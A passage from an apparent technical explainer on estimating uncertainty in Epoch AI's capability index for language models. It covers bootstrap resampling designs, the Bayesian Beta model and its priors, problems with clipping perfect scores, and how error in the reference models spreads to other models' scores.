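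A table of benchmark scores has two outermost units, because every score belongs to both a model and a benchmark. To see why this is difficult, take a complete table with R models and K benchmarks, and suppose each score is an overall average plus a model effect, a benchmark effect and a remainder. Write M, B and E for the variances of these three parts. The overall average of the table then has

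true variance = M/R + B/K + E/(RK)

variance from drawing single scores ≈ (M + B + E)/(RK)

variance from drawing models and benchmarks ≈ M/R + B/K + 3E/(RK)

Suppose 100 models are each scored on 40 benchmarks, and the standard deviations are 15 percentage points between models, 20 between benchmarks and 10 for the remaining variation in individual scores. The true standard error of the mean score is then 3.5 points. Resampling models and benchmarks separately also gives 3.5. Resampling individual scores gives 0.4, because it treats the 4,000 scores as independent even though they come from only 40 benchmarks.

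The 3 arises because a score's weight in a refit is the number of times its model was drawn multiplied by the number of times its benchmark was drawn. Each count has a mean of 1 and a variance of about 1, so its mean square is about 2. The mean square of the product is then about 4, and its variance about 3. Peter McCullagh proved in *Resampling and exchangeable arrays* (2000) that no bootstrap gets the variance exactly right for such tables. Art Owen's *The pigeonhole bootstrap* (2007) draws rows and columns independently, which overestimates the variance. Owen showed that this error stays small for large tables, even when many cells are empty.

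A single model's capability differs from the average of a table because the joint fit estimates the model and benchmark effects, as capabilities and difficulties, so only the remainder contributes error. Drawing a model twice also counts all its scores twice, which leaves its own capability roughly unchanged. To a first approximation, the threefold counting therefore applies only to error from the benchmark parameters. If each benchmark has 35 scores, this makes the interval about 3% too wide. If the benchmark parameters dominate the error, as in the earlier example where they raised a standard error from 1.9 to 4.6, the interval could be about 60% too wide.

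Drawing whole models also makes most refits impossible to rescale. Rescaling requires both reference models, but each refit leaves out about 37% of models, so only about 40% of refits include both.

### Four scores, and links that break

A model can enter the general index with four scores if all four are between 10% and 90% after normalisation. If the analyst resamples each model's scores separately, with replacement, there are 4⁴ = 256 equally likely draws of four scores, or 35 distinct resamples if order is ignored. All four scores appear in 9% of the draws, and any given benchmark is missing from 32%, or (3/4)⁴. In 4 of the 256 draws (1.6%), the same score appears four times, so the model's capability estimate depends on one benchmark.

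Drawing single scores from the whole table is riskier, because the number of scores per model also varies. A model with four scores would have no scores in about 2% of refits and only one distinct score in another 13%.

How much a model's capability estimate varies between refits depends on which benchmark scores remain in each resample. *A benchmark is a sensor* estimates that a score of 50% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath would place a model at 161.6 ± 0.75 points, while a score of 95% would place it at 176 ± 4. A refit that relies on a score near the benchmark's ceiling can therefore produce an estimate far from those of the other refits.

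Such jumps widen the interval, but small samples also tend to make it too narrow. The variance of four values around their own average is expected to be only three quarters of the true variance, and the bootstrap reproduces this smaller variance. Percentile intervals also don't account for how poorly four values determine the amount of noise. A nominal 90% percentile interval for the average of four normally distributed values contains the true average only about 75% of the time. A capability estimated from four similarly informative scores behaves much like such an average. *Field and Welsh* (2007), which Indeed's engineers cite, also found that resampling whole clusters understates the variance when there are few clusters.

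A resample can also leave out the benchmarks that put models on a common scale. Suppose only two benchmarks connect a group of older models to the newer ones. If the analyst draws 59 benchmarks from 59 with replacement, both are missing in 13% of refits, and the remaining scores contain no information about how far apart the two groups are. With three connecting benchmarks, all three are missing in just under 5% of refits.

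The fit still returns an answer, because the penalty on large parameters determines one. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* gives the penalty in the older least-squares method as

0.1/(M + 2B − 2) × (sum of all squared capabilities, difficulties and slopes)

Here M is the number of models and B the number of benchmarks, so the denominator is the number of free parameters. For a table the size of Ho and colleagues', the penalty on a capability would act like a prior with a standard deviation of roughly 90 ECI points. This would change an ordinary estimate by no more than a fraction of a point. In a refit with broken links, however, the penalty alone determines the distance between the two groups. If this happens in 13% of refits, these arbitrary distances can determine where a 90% interval ends.

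Complete breaks are probably rare in the ECI, because Epoch AI runs its own set of benchmarks on many of the same models. Weak links are more likely. An analyst could discard the disconnected refits, but the remaining ones would describe only the resamples that kept the links intact.

### Random weights and simulated scores

A better solution is to keep every score and vary how much it counts. The Bayesian bootstrap, which Donald Rubin proposed in 1981, gives each score a random positive weight, usually drawn from an exponential distribution with a mean of 1. The fit then minimises the weighted sum of squared errors. Because every weight is positive, no link breaks completely. For a model with four scores, the chance that one of them has more than 90% of the weight is 0.4%.

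The drawback is that the weights vary a little less than the counts in an ordinary bootstrap. With four scores, the standard error is about 23% too small on average, compared with 13% for ordinary resampling. The difference soon becomes negligible as the number of scores grows.

Weights can also vary models and benchmarks together. Owen and Dean Eckles showed in 2012 that one can give every row and every column a random weight and multiply the two to get each cell's weight. Like the pigeonhole bootstrap, this method is mildly conservative, but it keeps both reference models in every refit.

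A *parametric* bootstrap simulates new scores instead of resampling the observed ones. It takes the expected score for each tested pair of model and benchmark, adds random noise, refits everything and repeats. The simulated table has the same filled cells as the real one, so a model with four scores always has four. Because the analyst knows the capabilities used to simulate the scores, the refits also show whether the method systematically over- or underestimates them.

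The disadvantage is that the simulated noise has to be realistic. If the analyst estimates its size from the residuals without correcting for the number of parameters, the intervals will be too narrow. Independent noise also omits strengths that a model shows across related benchmarks. The analyst can add these by giving each simulated model a random bonus on, say, all coding benchmarks, but then has to estimate how large the bonuses should be. Simulation is still a useful check on the other designs when the table is sparse, especially for models with few scores.

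### The earlier ECI intervals

Before it used the Bayesian model, Epoch AI calculated intervals for the general index from 500 bootstrap refits of the least-squares method. It published a set of these intervals with its analysis of frontier models, based on data from 1 September 2026, and used the same refits to estimate the uncertainty in trend slopes. Epoch AI does not explain what it resampled.

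Epoch AI is unlikely to have resampled whole models for the general index, because the reference models would then have been missing from most of the 500 refits. For the domain-specific indices, which still use the older least-squares method, it resamples scores within each model. The simplest explanation is that it did the same for the general index, then refitted all capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. The published figures would also be consistent with resampling single scores from the whole table or resampling whole benchmarks.

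| Model | ECI | 90% interval | Points below | Points above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 149.63 | 148.55 to 150.84 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.48 | 159.33 to 165.76 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| GPT-4o (Nov 2024) | 129.36 | 125.03 to 131.22 | 4.3 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (Dec 2024) | 135.16 | 124.33 to 136.92 | 10.8 | 1.8 |
| Qwen3-Max | 143.82 | 140.52 to 157.77 | 3.3 | 14.0 |

The interval for Qwen3-Max, a model from Alibaba, extends four times as far above the estimate as below it. This is probably because one or two of the model's scores are much lower than the rest would predict, so its estimate jumps when a refit leaves them out. Gemini 2.0 Flash shows the opposite pattern. In both cases, the interval mostly reflects inconsistency among the model's benchmark scores.

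GPT-4o's interval seems to be lopsided for another reason. Ten other models with scores between 128.5 and 131 have intervals, and all ten intervals extend at least twice as far down as up. The models come from six developers, but they all score close to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is fixed at 130. If Sonnet's raw capability rises sharply in some refits, rescaling must lower the scores of models near it.

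When refitted scores fall unevenly around the original estimate, the choice of interval matters. *Bootstrap confidence intervals* (Justus, Rodrigues and Sousa, 2024) compares five types, including percentile intervals and intervals based on the bootstrap standard error. Another option reflects the percentiles around the estimate, because if refits tend to be above the estimate, the estimate is probably above the true score. For Qwen3-Max, this would replace the percentile interval of 140.5–157.8 with 129.9–147.1, so the same 500 refits can give very different ranges for the model's capability.

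Saturated benchmarks can make the bootstrap distribution extend further above the estimate than below it. In that case the percentile interval is safer, because an interval that reflects the distribution around the estimate would wrongly extend further below it.

*Bias-corrected* intervals also use percentiles of the refits, but shift them when the estimate is not at the median. If 70% of refits fall below the estimate, the correction replaces the 5th and 95th percentiles with the 28th and 99.6th. With 500 refits, the upper end would then depend on the highest two or three values. A further refinement, BCa, also adjusts for a standard error that changes with the true value. In Indeed's simulations, BCa made no measurable difference for simple accuracy but gave a small, consistent improvement for Cohen's κ, a more skewed measure of agreement. Capability estimates are skewed too, so a correction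 might help, but it would take several thousand refits and could not make up for having only four scores.

### The domain-specific intervals

Epoch AI also publishes indices for mathematics and software engineering, which use only the benchmarks in that domain. Their difficulties and slopes come from the Bayesian fit of the general index, while least squares estimates the capabilities. The intervals combine the two methods:

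1. Take one posterior draw from the general index, which supplies a complete set of difficulties and slopes.
2. For each model, draw with replacement from its scores on the domain's benchmarks.
3. Keep the difficulties and slopes fixed and refit only the capabilities.
4. Do this ten times for each posterior draw. With the usual 1,000 or so draws, this gives about 10,000 refits, and the interval runs from their 5th to their 95th percentile.

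A model needs only two benchmarks in the domain with normalised scores between 5% and 95%. If it has exactly two, one score might imply a capability of 152 and the other 158. With the difficulties and slopes held fixed, a quarter of resamples contain only the first score, a quarter contain only the second and half contain both, so the 5th and 95th percentiles are 152 and 158. Two independent, equally precise measurements fall on opposite sides of the true value only half the time, so this nominal 90% interval would have only 50% coverage. If both scores implied 155, the interval would have zero width. Varying the difficulties and slopes widens the published interval, but only to reflect the uncertainty in those parameters.

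Combining a posterior with a bootstrap can count the same error twice. *Bayesian bootstrap and bagging*, in the user's guide for the Bayesian statistics program Stan, describes refitting the posterior on each resampled dataset and pooling the results. The pooled intervals are typically wider than those from a single fit to the original data. If the statistical model is correct and there is plenty of data, the variance roughly doubles, because the spread within each posterior and the spread between resamples both measure the same noise.

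Epoch AI's scheme largely avoids this. The posterior draws account for uncertainty about the benchmarks, and the resampling accounts for chance variation in the model's own scores. The two overlap slightly because a model's scores also help to determine the benchmarks' difficulties, but on a benchmark with 35 scores each model contributes only about 3% of the evidence. In a simplified linear version of the fit, the two parts add up to the correct variance, except that resampling a small number of scores underestimates the variance from chance, by a quarter with four scores and by half with two.

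The larger risk is therefore that the intervals omit a source of error. Epoch AI rescales the domain-specific results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is again at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, but doesn't say whether it does this in every refit. If it rescales only once, the intervals omit the error from these two reference models doing unusually well or badly by chance on the domain's benchmarks, which may be few. The error in a mathematics index rightly excludes a model's general mathematical ability, because that is what the index measures.

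The Cyber ECI needs a different first step because the general index contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks. Epoch AI adds 34 of them and repeats the joint fit with the older least-squares method. It then takes 200 sets of benchmark parameters from bootstrap samples of that fit, instead of from posterior draws, and resamples each model's scores ten times per set, for 2,000 refits in all. This also avoids counting the random variation in a model's scores twice, since the second stage keeps only the difficulties and slopes from the first and goes back to the original scores. But the refits use only 200 different sets of benchmark parameters. Where the difficulty of a new benchmark is the main source of error, each end of the interval depends on about ten of those sets, and rerunning the procedure could move it by around 15% of a standard error.

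## Bayesian hierarchical fitting and credible intervals

A bootstrap interval for a model with four scores depends heavily on how well those four scores agree. Other models' scores on the same benchmarks provide far more information about how noisy each benchmark is, and a Bayesian model can use it. Epoch AI switched the general index to such a model on 4 November 2026. Emilia Álvarez and Barry, who wrote the report on the change, say it was made because the uncertainty estimates are better justified and readers can compare models directly. For example, Bogaart and colleagues put the probability that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 at 72%, meaning that Astra has the higher capability in 72% of posterior draws.

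Changing the method moved scores by about 1 point on average for models stronger than GPT-4. This is about as large as the standard error for a well-measured model such as o3, whose earlier bootstrap interval from Epoch AI ran from 145.34 to 148.51, corresponding to a standard error of about 1 point. Neither method's interval accounts for this shift.

New data can change a score more than a new fitting method does. Astra's score rose from 166 in mid-September, according to Epoch AI's staff page *Alexander Barry*, to 169 in November. Bogaart and colleagues report that the new method had no notable effect on frontier models, so most of the rise probably came from additional benchmark results.

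### Scores as draws from a Beta distribution

The Bayesian model keeps the logistic equation for the expected score, μ = σ(α_b[C_m − D_b]). It adds a probability distribution for the actual score y:

y ~ Beta(μφ_b, (1 − μ)φ_b), where φ_b = 1/(4σ_b²) − 1

Here σ_b is the noise level of benchmark b, not the logistic function σ. A Beta distribution covers only values between 0 and 1, so it gives no probability to a score such as 105%. Its two arguments behave like counts of right and wrong answers. Their ratio sets the mean, and a larger total makes the distribution narrower. The variance is μ(1 − μ)/(φ_b + 1), so the standard deviation is 2σ_b√(μ(1 − μ)).

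With σ_b = 0.10, φ_b is 24. If a model's expected score is 50%, its score then follows a Beta(12, 12) distribution, which is symmetric with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If its expected score is 95%, the distribution is Beta(22.8, 1.2). The standard deviation falls to 4.4 points, and nearly all large deviations are below the expected score.

Epoch AI lets the noise level σ_b differ between benchmarks, so their weights differ too. For a model in the middle of the range, a benchmark with noise of 5 percentage points has about four times the weight of one with noise of 10. The older least-squares fit gave every squared error the same weight. The new weighting is more efficient if the noise levels are right, but it could give extra weight to groups of near-duplicate benchmarks. For example, scores on old and new versions of the same mathematics test will tend to agree, so the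 fit may estimate low noise for both.

### Flat priors and hierarchical priors

Epoch AI sets priors and fits everything on a raw scale, then converts each posterior draw to ECI points so that the reference models have no uncertainty.

| Parameter | Prior | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Capability C_m | Uniform from −50 to 50 | None |
| Difficulty D_b | Uniform from −50 to 50 | Difficulties add up to 0, which fixes the origin |
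| Slope α_b | LogNormal(0, τ_α) | Slopes multiply to 1, which fixes the unit |
| Noise σ_b | LogNormal(ln σ_median, τ_σ) | Between 0 and 0.5 |
| Spread of slopes τ_α | LogNormal(ln 0.5, 0.5) | None |
| Typical noise σ_median | LogNormal(ln 0.1, 0.5) | None |
| Spread of noise levels τ_σ | LogNormal(ln 0.5, 0.5) | None |

A quantity has a LogNormal distribution if its logarithm is normally distributed. With τ_α = 0.5, 90% of slopes lie between 0.44 and 2.3 times the typical slope. The prior for σ_median puts the typical noise between 4 and 23 percentage points with 90% probability, a range that includes the typical miss of 10 points in Ho and colleagues' fit.

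The last three rows make the model *hierarchical*. Epoch AI estimates the spread of the benchmarks' slopes and noise levels from the data rather than fixing it in advance. That spread determines how far each benchmark's own estimate moves towards the typical value. Statisticians call this *partial pooling*.

The two FrontierMath scores in the first section show why it helps. They imply a slope of 0.31 and a difficulty of 146.6, but with noise of 10 percentage points, the standard error of the slope is about 0.28, almost as large as the slope itself. On a logarithmic scale the standard error s is about 0.9. The pooled estimate is then roughly a weighted average, with

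weight on the benchmark's own scores = τ_α²/(τ_α² + s²)

If τ_α is 0.5, this weight is only 24%. Suppose the typical slope on the ECI scale is 0.13, about midway between WeirdML's and ARC-AGI's. Pooling then lowers the new benchmark's slope from 0.31 to about 0.16. The estimated difficulty rises from 146.6 to about 152, because a shallower curve must lie further right to give the same low scores. If 20 models had taken the benchmark, half of them 5 points below its difficulty and half 5 points above, s would be about 0.1 and the weight on the benchmark's own scores would be 96%.

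Pooling therefore has the most effect on new benchmarks, and its effect shrinks as results come in. It is likely to help if new benchmarks resemble old ones. If this benchmark's true slope were 0.31, the fit would overestimate its difficulty by about 5 points until stronger models were tested on it.

With separate noise levels, joint maximum likelihood could shrink one benchmark's noise to zero. Sampling from the posterior avoids this because it accounts for both how well the best parameter values fit and how many values fit well. Matching 35 scores to within a tiny error requires 35 capabilities to take almost exact values. As the error shrinks, the likelihood at the peak grows, but the region around the peak shrinks at the same rate. The LogNormal prior then makes very small noise levels improbable.

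In Neyman and Scott's example, putting a flat prior on each object's size and averaging over it makes the estimate of the instrument's variance converge to the true value v instead of v/2. Averaging over capabilities in the Bayesian ECI should likewise make its noise estimate less prone to underestimation than the one from uncorrected least-squares residuals.

### Models with few informative scores

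Epoch AI pools slopes and noise levels but not capabilities. It gives each capability a flat prior between −50 and 50, so a new model's estimate is not pulled towards the average of other models, its developer's earlier releases or what is usual for its release date. This avoids the downward bias that a penalty or a normal population distribution gives to record-setting models. However, a model with little data keeps the estimate its few scores imply, with a wide interval.

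The prior's limits are too wide to matter in ordinary cases. If the typical ECI slope is between 0.08 and 0.21, the prior's range of −50 to 50 covers between 480 and 1,250 ECI points.

The prior is flat in capability, but it favors expected scores near 0% and 100%. On a benchmark in the middle of the raw scale with a slope of 1, expected scores between 1% and 99% take up only about 9 of the 100 units, so before seeing any data, the prior gives a new model a probability of about 91% of having an expected score outside that range. A prior that makes every expected score equally likely would also be reasonable. It would lower the estimate by about half a point for a model with four scores of 90% on benchmarks with a slope of 0.13 and noise of 0.10, and by about 2 points for a model with just one such score. The rule that a model needs four scores between 10% and 90% keeps the choice of prior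 from having much effect.

The Beta distribution also handles those four scores of 90% better than a sum of squared errors, which left the model's error bar without an upper end. Under the Beta distribution, a score of 90% becomes steadily less probable as the expected score approaches 100%. At high capabilities, each score multiplies the posterior by roughly e^(−α_b) for every additional point of capability. If the difficulties and slopes were known, the model's 90% interval would be finite and about 7 points wide.

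The new intervals also depend less on whether a model's scores agree. A bootstrap gives a model a wide interval if its scores disagree, as Qwen3-Max's probably did. The Bayesian fit estimates noise mostly from how all models did on each benchmark, so disagreement among one model's scores hardly changes the width of its interval. For example, four scores near 50%, with a slope of 0.13 and noise of 0.10, give an interval about 5 points wide before allowing for errors in the benchmark parameters.

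This is clearly better for an AI model whose scores agree by luck, which might otherwise get an interval of almost no width, but worse for one that really is more uneven than others. The statistical model has a noise level for each benchmark but none for each AI model, so an unusually specialised AI model gets an interval suited to an ordinary one. It also treats deviations on related benchmarks as independent, as the least-squares fit did.

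### Sampling the posterior

No formula gives the posterior for several hundred connected parameters, so Epoch AI draws samples from it using the No-U-Turn Sampler (NUTS) in the Python library PyMC. For each draw, NUTS simulates a ball rolling after a random push across a landscape where more probable values lie lower, then picks a point on the ball's path. It stops extending the path when the path starts to turn back or has doubled in length ten times, the limit Epoch AI sets.

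Capability, difficulty and slope are hard to sample because changes in one can offset changes in another. If every newer model were a little more capable and every newer benchmark a little harder, most expected scores would stay the same. The posterior distribution therefore has long, narrow regions of high probability, and a sampler that adjusts only for the width of each parameter separately moves along them slowly. Epoch AI first runs a pilot with 1,000 tuning steps and 1,000 draws in each of four chains to estimate how the parameters vary together. The main fit uses these correlations to transform the parameters so that the regions are rounder. It needs 500 tuning steps and 1,000 draws per chain, compared with about 12,000 draws without the pilot.

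Every fit has to meet three standards:

- No divergences. A divergence is a simulated path that breaks down numerically, often because the sampler cannot enter some narrow part of the posterior.
- A bulk effective sample size of at least 400 for every parameter. Successive draws resemble each other, and this is the number of independent draws that would be equally informative about the centre of the distribution.
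- An R̂ of at most 1.01. This statistic compares the spread across chains with the spread within them, and it exceeds 1 if chains have settled in different places.

If a fit fails, Epoch AI reruns it with up to 16,000 draws per chain. As a last resort, it goes back to the method without the pilot correlations, using up to 32,000 draws per chain.

With the minimum of 400 independent draws, the random error is 5% of the posterior standard deviation for the posterior mean and about 10% for each end of a 90% interval. If a capability's posterior standard deviation is 1 point, the error at each end is about 0.1 points, which is too small to matter. The 10% figure is only approximate because bulk effective sample size describes the centre of the distribution, and the tails can mix more slowly. PyMC's companion tools report a separate effective sample size for the tails.

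The published score is the mean of a model's posterior draws, and the interval runs from their 5th to their 95th percentile. If the posterior is skewed, the mean lies further towards the long tail than the most probable value does. Passing all three checks shows that the sampler has explored the posterior properly, but it is not evidence that the Beta distribution, the priors or the independence assumption are right.

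### Why perfect scores cause trouble

The Beta distribution cannot produce a score of exactly 0% or 100%. For a score y, the logarithm of its density contains the terms ln(y), which is infinite at 0, and ln(1 − y), which is infinite at 1. Epoch AI therefore clips scores to the range from 0.001 to 0.999 before fitting, so a model that answered every question correctly is treated as if it had scored 99.9%.

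Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, criticised this step 13 days after the change. The reason for the sensitivity follows from the likelihood. The effect of one score on a capability estimate depends on how quickly the log-likelihood rises with C:

pull on C = α_b·μ(1 − μ)·φ_b·[logit(y) − average logit expected at C]

where logit(y) = ln(y/(1 − y)). The pull is linear in logit(y), and logit(y) has no upper limit. It is 4.6 for a score of 0.99, 6.9 for 0.999 and 9.2 for 0.9999, so each additional nine adds 2.3. A change of less than one percentage point in the clipping limit, which looks like a technicality, doubles the logit.

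The table shows how this can affect a capability estimate. In each row, a model has an estimated capability of 160 or 174 from its other scores, with a standard error of 3 points, and a perfect score on a benchmark with ARC-AGI's difficulty and slope. The entries are the most probable capabilities after adding the perfect score, with the benchmark's parameters held fixed.

| Other scores imply | Noise σ_b | Clipped to 0.99 | Clipped to 0.999 | Clipped to 0.9999 |
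|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 0.10 | 161.0 | 162.7 | 163.8 |
| 160 | 0.05 | 163.0 | 165.7 | 167.3 |
| 174 | 0.10 | 172.3 | 172.6 | 172.9 |

Depending on the limit, the model at 160 gains between 1 and 3.8 points, or between 3 and 7.3 if the benchmark has little noise. The data don't favour any column over the others. Shifts of this size are possible but not typical in the real index, because a model has more scores there and the fit can account for surprising results by raising its estimate of the benchmark's noise. Models with several perfect scores and few others are the most sensitive to the limit. If a reference model has perfect scores, the limit can also slightly stretch or compress the whole scale.

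In the last row, a perfect score *lowers* the capability estimate. The score is clipped to 0.999, a value that is most probable for a model with a capability of 166.5. A model at 174 has an expected score of 99.8%, but under the Beta distribution more than half of its scores would be within one millionth of 100%, so 99.9% is low by comparison. Yet the model answered every question correctly, and a better result is impossible on a benchmark with a few hundred questions.

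The same feature affects interval widths. The earlier standard errors used only the expected score, so a saturated benchmark added almost no information. The full Beta likelihood also uses the score's exact distance from 100%. For a model far above the benchmark's difficulty, this distance adds information of α_b², no matter how far above it is.

| Standard error from WeirdML and ARC-AGI together, noise 0.10 | Capability 145.4 | Capability 160 | Capability 174 |
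|---|---|---|---|
| Using the expected score only | 1.8 | 3.6 | 7.9 |
| Using the full Beta likelihood | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.1 |

At the ability level of the best current models, the Beta likelihood cuts the standard error almost in half. This reduction would be genuine if scores could distinguish 99.99% from 99.9999%, but it is an artefact when most of these scores come from a clipping rule. The credible intervals of frontier models with saturated scores are therefore probably too narrow.

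Scores of zero have the same effect. On a benchmark like this one, a score of 0% clipped to 0.001 is most probable at a capability of about 124, so it lowers the capability estimates of models above that level and raises those of models below it. Hard new benchmarks produce many zeros, and the index keeps all of them for any model that qualifies.

### Alternatives to clipping

A perfect score on 30 questions is much weaker evidence than a perfect score on 1,000. A model with a 97% chance of answering each question correctly will get all 30 right 40% of the time. A Beta distribution with the same mean and noise of 0.10 has almost the same standard deviation, but assigns only a 7% probability to scores above 99.9%.

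The most direct remedy is to model the number of correct answers. In a *beta-binomial* model, the chance of success first varies around μ according to a Beta distribution, which allows for a model's uneven strengths and unusual prompts. The number correct then follows a binomial distribution with N questions. A perfect score has an ordinary probability that rises towards 1 with capability, so it needs no clipping and can never lower an estimate. For the model at 160 in the table, with the Beta part unchanged, a perfect score gives:

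- 161.3 if the benchmark has 30 questions
- 162.1 if it has 100
- 163.6 if it has 1,000

Epoch AI's fixed limit gives 162.7 regardless of the number of questions, N. Modeling scores as counts of correct answers is difficult because leaderboards often publish only a percentage, some benchmarks award partial credit, and some scores are averages over several runs. If N is known approximately, an analyst could at least clip scores at 1 − 1/(2N), which is 0.983 for 30 questions and 0.9995 for 1,000.

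Another option is to give scores of exactly 0% and 100% their own probabilities and use the Beta distribution only for scores in between. The statistical model then has to specify how the probability of a perfect score rises with capability, because otherwise a perfect score would provide no information about capability. This requires extra parameters for each benchmark, and two or three perfect scores are barely enough to estimate them. Partial pooling would help here as well.

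A simpler version keeps the Beta distribution but treats a score of 100% as "at least 99.9%" and uses the probability of that range instead of the density at one point. This adds no parameters. In the example it gives 163.6, the same as a perfect score on 1,000 questions, so the 99.9% cutoff still has to suit the size of the benchmark.

Benchmarks can also stop short of 100%. If 5% of the official answers are wrong, the best possible model will score about 95%. The logistic curve has no such ceiling, so on a benchmark with ARC-AGI's parameters it would place every model that reaches 95% at about 159, even if its real capability were 175. Multiplying the curve by an estimated ceiling d corrects this:

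expected score = d·σ(α_b[C_m − D_b])

Ceilings are hard to estimate until several models have reached them, since a low ceiling and a shallow slope predict similar scores for weaker models. If every benchmark a model took has a ceiling below 100%, the likelihood stops falling as capability rises, so the upper end of a very strong model's interval would depend on the flat prior's arbitrary limit of 50. Anyone who adds ceilings would probably need a more informative prior on capability, which Epoch AI has so far avoided.

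Guessing puts a floor under expected scores, which Ho and colleagues set at 25% for four-option questions. The analyst can add a floor c to the equation, making it c + (1 − c)·σ(α_b[C_m − D_b]), or rescale scores to (y − c)/(1 − c) before fitting, so that guessing scores zero. Epoch AI's entry rule refers to scores "after normalization". If that means this rescaling, Yi-34B-Chat's 15% on GPQA Diamond becomes −13%, which clipping would turn into 0.1%. A formatting problem would then count as strong evidence of low capability. With the floor in the equation, the fit would treat the same score as an ordinary error of about 10 percentage points.

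The beta-binomial fits the problem best of these options because it ties the strength of the evidence to the number of questions. Floors and ceilings deal with separate errors and could be added to it. Until Epoch AI has question counts for most of its scores, it could easily refit the index with limits of 0.99 and 0.9999 to see which published scores depend on the choice of limit.

### Other routes to a posterior

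The ECI uses one total per model and benchmark. Evaluators who run their own tests have more detailed results, often with repeated runs nested within tasks, tasks within skill areas, and skill areas within an evaluation. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues present a hierarchical Bayesian framework for such data in *HiBayES*, published by the UK AI Security Institute. They point out that testing the most advanced systems is expensive, which leaves evaluators with few runs per task.

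In a simple model of this kind, the log-odds of success on a task are the sum of an overall level, an effect for the skill area and an effect for the task. Each layer has its own estimated spread, so partial pooling works much as it does for the ECI's slopes. Suppose an AI agent fails a task in all five attempts, and related tasks have an average success rate of 30%, with a spread of about 23 percentage points. The observed success rate for the task is 0%, but the hierarchical estimate is about 11%. After 50 failures in 50 attempts, the estimate is below 2%.

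Nested models separate run-to-run variation from variation between tasks, two sources that the ECI combines into σ_b. Unlike a linked scale, they put two AI models on a common scale only if both were tested on the same or overlapping tasks. A nested model could estimate each benchmark score and its uncertainty, and a linked scale could then use both.

Sampling is practical for the ECI because it has only a few hundred parameters, while a model with separate parameters for every question can have a hundred thousand. The *Laplace approximation* is an alternative that takes much less computation. It finds the peak of the posterior and replaces the posterior with a normal distribution centred there, whose width is set by the curvature at the peak. It is the Bayesian counterpart of standard errors from the information matrix.

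*Laplace-PSN-IRT* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) applies a Laplace approximation to a neural network that estimates an ability for each of 12 language models and four properties for each of 29,309 questions: difficulty, slope, a guessing floor and a ceiling. To keep the calculation manageable, the approximation covers only the network's final layer. It also computes the uncertainty in abilities with the question properties held fixed, and vice versa.

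The result was evaluated by its *calibration error* on answers withheld from the fit, which is the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. For example, answers predicted to be right 80% of the time should be right about 80% of the time. The error was 0.05 to 0.07 when only the abilities varied. It rose to between 0.18 and 0.26 when difficulties and slopes varied together, and ten times as much data did not reduce it. With the slopes fixed and only the difficulties varying, the error fell to 0.08. A joint approximation for abilities and questions did worse than separate approximations.

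Mandujano Reyes attributes the failure to the product of slope and difficulty in the logistic equation. Many combinations of the two fit the answers almost equally well, and they lie along a curve. A normal distribution can only cover a straight, oval region, which includes many combinations that fit badly. The ECI's equation contains the same product. NUTS can sample along the curve, which is a good reason for Epoch AI to use it despite the computation it requires.

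Fixing the slopes restores calibration but omits a source of error that can be large, as it was for the hard benchmark described earlier. Accounting for uncertainty in question difficulty also makes the questions look much less saturated. At the ability of the strongest of the 12 models, 88% of questions provide almost no information when difficulties are set to their point estimates, but only 6.5% do after averaging over plausible difficulties. This did not lead to a better way of choosing questions, since random subsets recovered the full ranking about as well or better.

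Only 2 of the 66 pairs of models differed with more than 95% probability. Mandujano Reyes takes this as evidence that the leaderboard cannot separate most models, but the ability intervals look implausibly wide. The abilities range from −7.4 to 6.8, and at least one pair nearly 11 units apart counts as indistinguishable, which implies a standard error of more than 6 units for the difference. With about 20,000 answers per model, the standard error of a model's accuracy should be below half a percentage point. The calibration test did not reveal this problem because it checks predictions of single answers, averaged over all models and questions, rather than how often the intervals contain the true ability.

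## Reference models, score differences and ranks

The same error can affect two models' scores, so their separate intervals do not show how certain the difference between the scores is. If a fit overestimates the difficulty of a hard benchmark, every model that did well on it gets a capability score that is too high. On the ECI, the two reference models are another source of shared error.

### How the reference models' errors spread

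Epoch AI rescales each posterior draw in the same way as a bootstrap refit:

ECI score of model m = 130 + 20·(C_m − C_Sonnet)/(C_GPT-5 − C_Sonnet)

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 therefore each have a fixed score across all draws. Their raw capabilities are still uncertain in the fit, and the formula transfers that uncertainty to every other model's score.

If GPT-5 is really 1 point more capable than the fit estimates, the raw gap between the reference models is 5% larger than estimated. A model with a score of 166 is 36 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Correcting the gap reduces this to 36/1.05 = 34.3 points, so the model's score falls by 1.7, to 164.3. A model at 164 falls by 1.6, to 162.4, so the difference between the two models barely changes.

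For small errors, write e for the error in each raw capability, measured in ECI points, and t for (score − 130)/20. Then

error in the ECI score ≈ e_m − (1 − t)·e_Sonnet − t·e_GPT-5

The table assumes that every raw capability has an independent standard error of 1 point.

| ECI score | Effect of 1 point too much for Sonnet | Effect of 1 point too much for GPT-5 | Standard error of the ECI score |
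|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | −2.0 | +1.0 | 2.4 |
| 140 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1.2 |
| 150 (a model other than GPT-5) | 0 | −1.0 | 1.4 |
| 166 | +0.8 | −1.8 | 2.2 |
| 174 | +1.2 | −2.2 | 2.7 |

Scores between those of the reference models are interpolated and gain little error. Scores outside that range are extrapolated, and current frontier models are far outside it. In this example, the scores of two models at 164 and 166 have a correlation of 0.78, although their raw errors are independent.

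In the data Epoch AI published for 1 September 2026, intervals widen with distance from GPT-5's score. The 90% interval is 2.7 points wide for GLM-5.1 (a score of 150.9), 3.7 for GPT-5.4 (156.5) and 5.8 for Claude Opus 5 (161.6). Saturated benchmarks would also widen the intervals, so the widths alone don't show how much of the widening comes from the reference models.

Each reference model's standard error can be roughly estimated from a model with a similar score. GLM-5.1's interval implies a standard error of 0.8, which combines its own error with GPT-5's. If the two contribute equally to the variance, GPT-5's standard error is about 0.6. The same reasoning for GPT-4o, which scores close to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, gives Sonnet a standard error of about 1.3. These two reference errors would then account for about two fifths of the variance in the score of Claude Fable 5, the highest-scoring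 model at that date.

### Other ways to fix the scale

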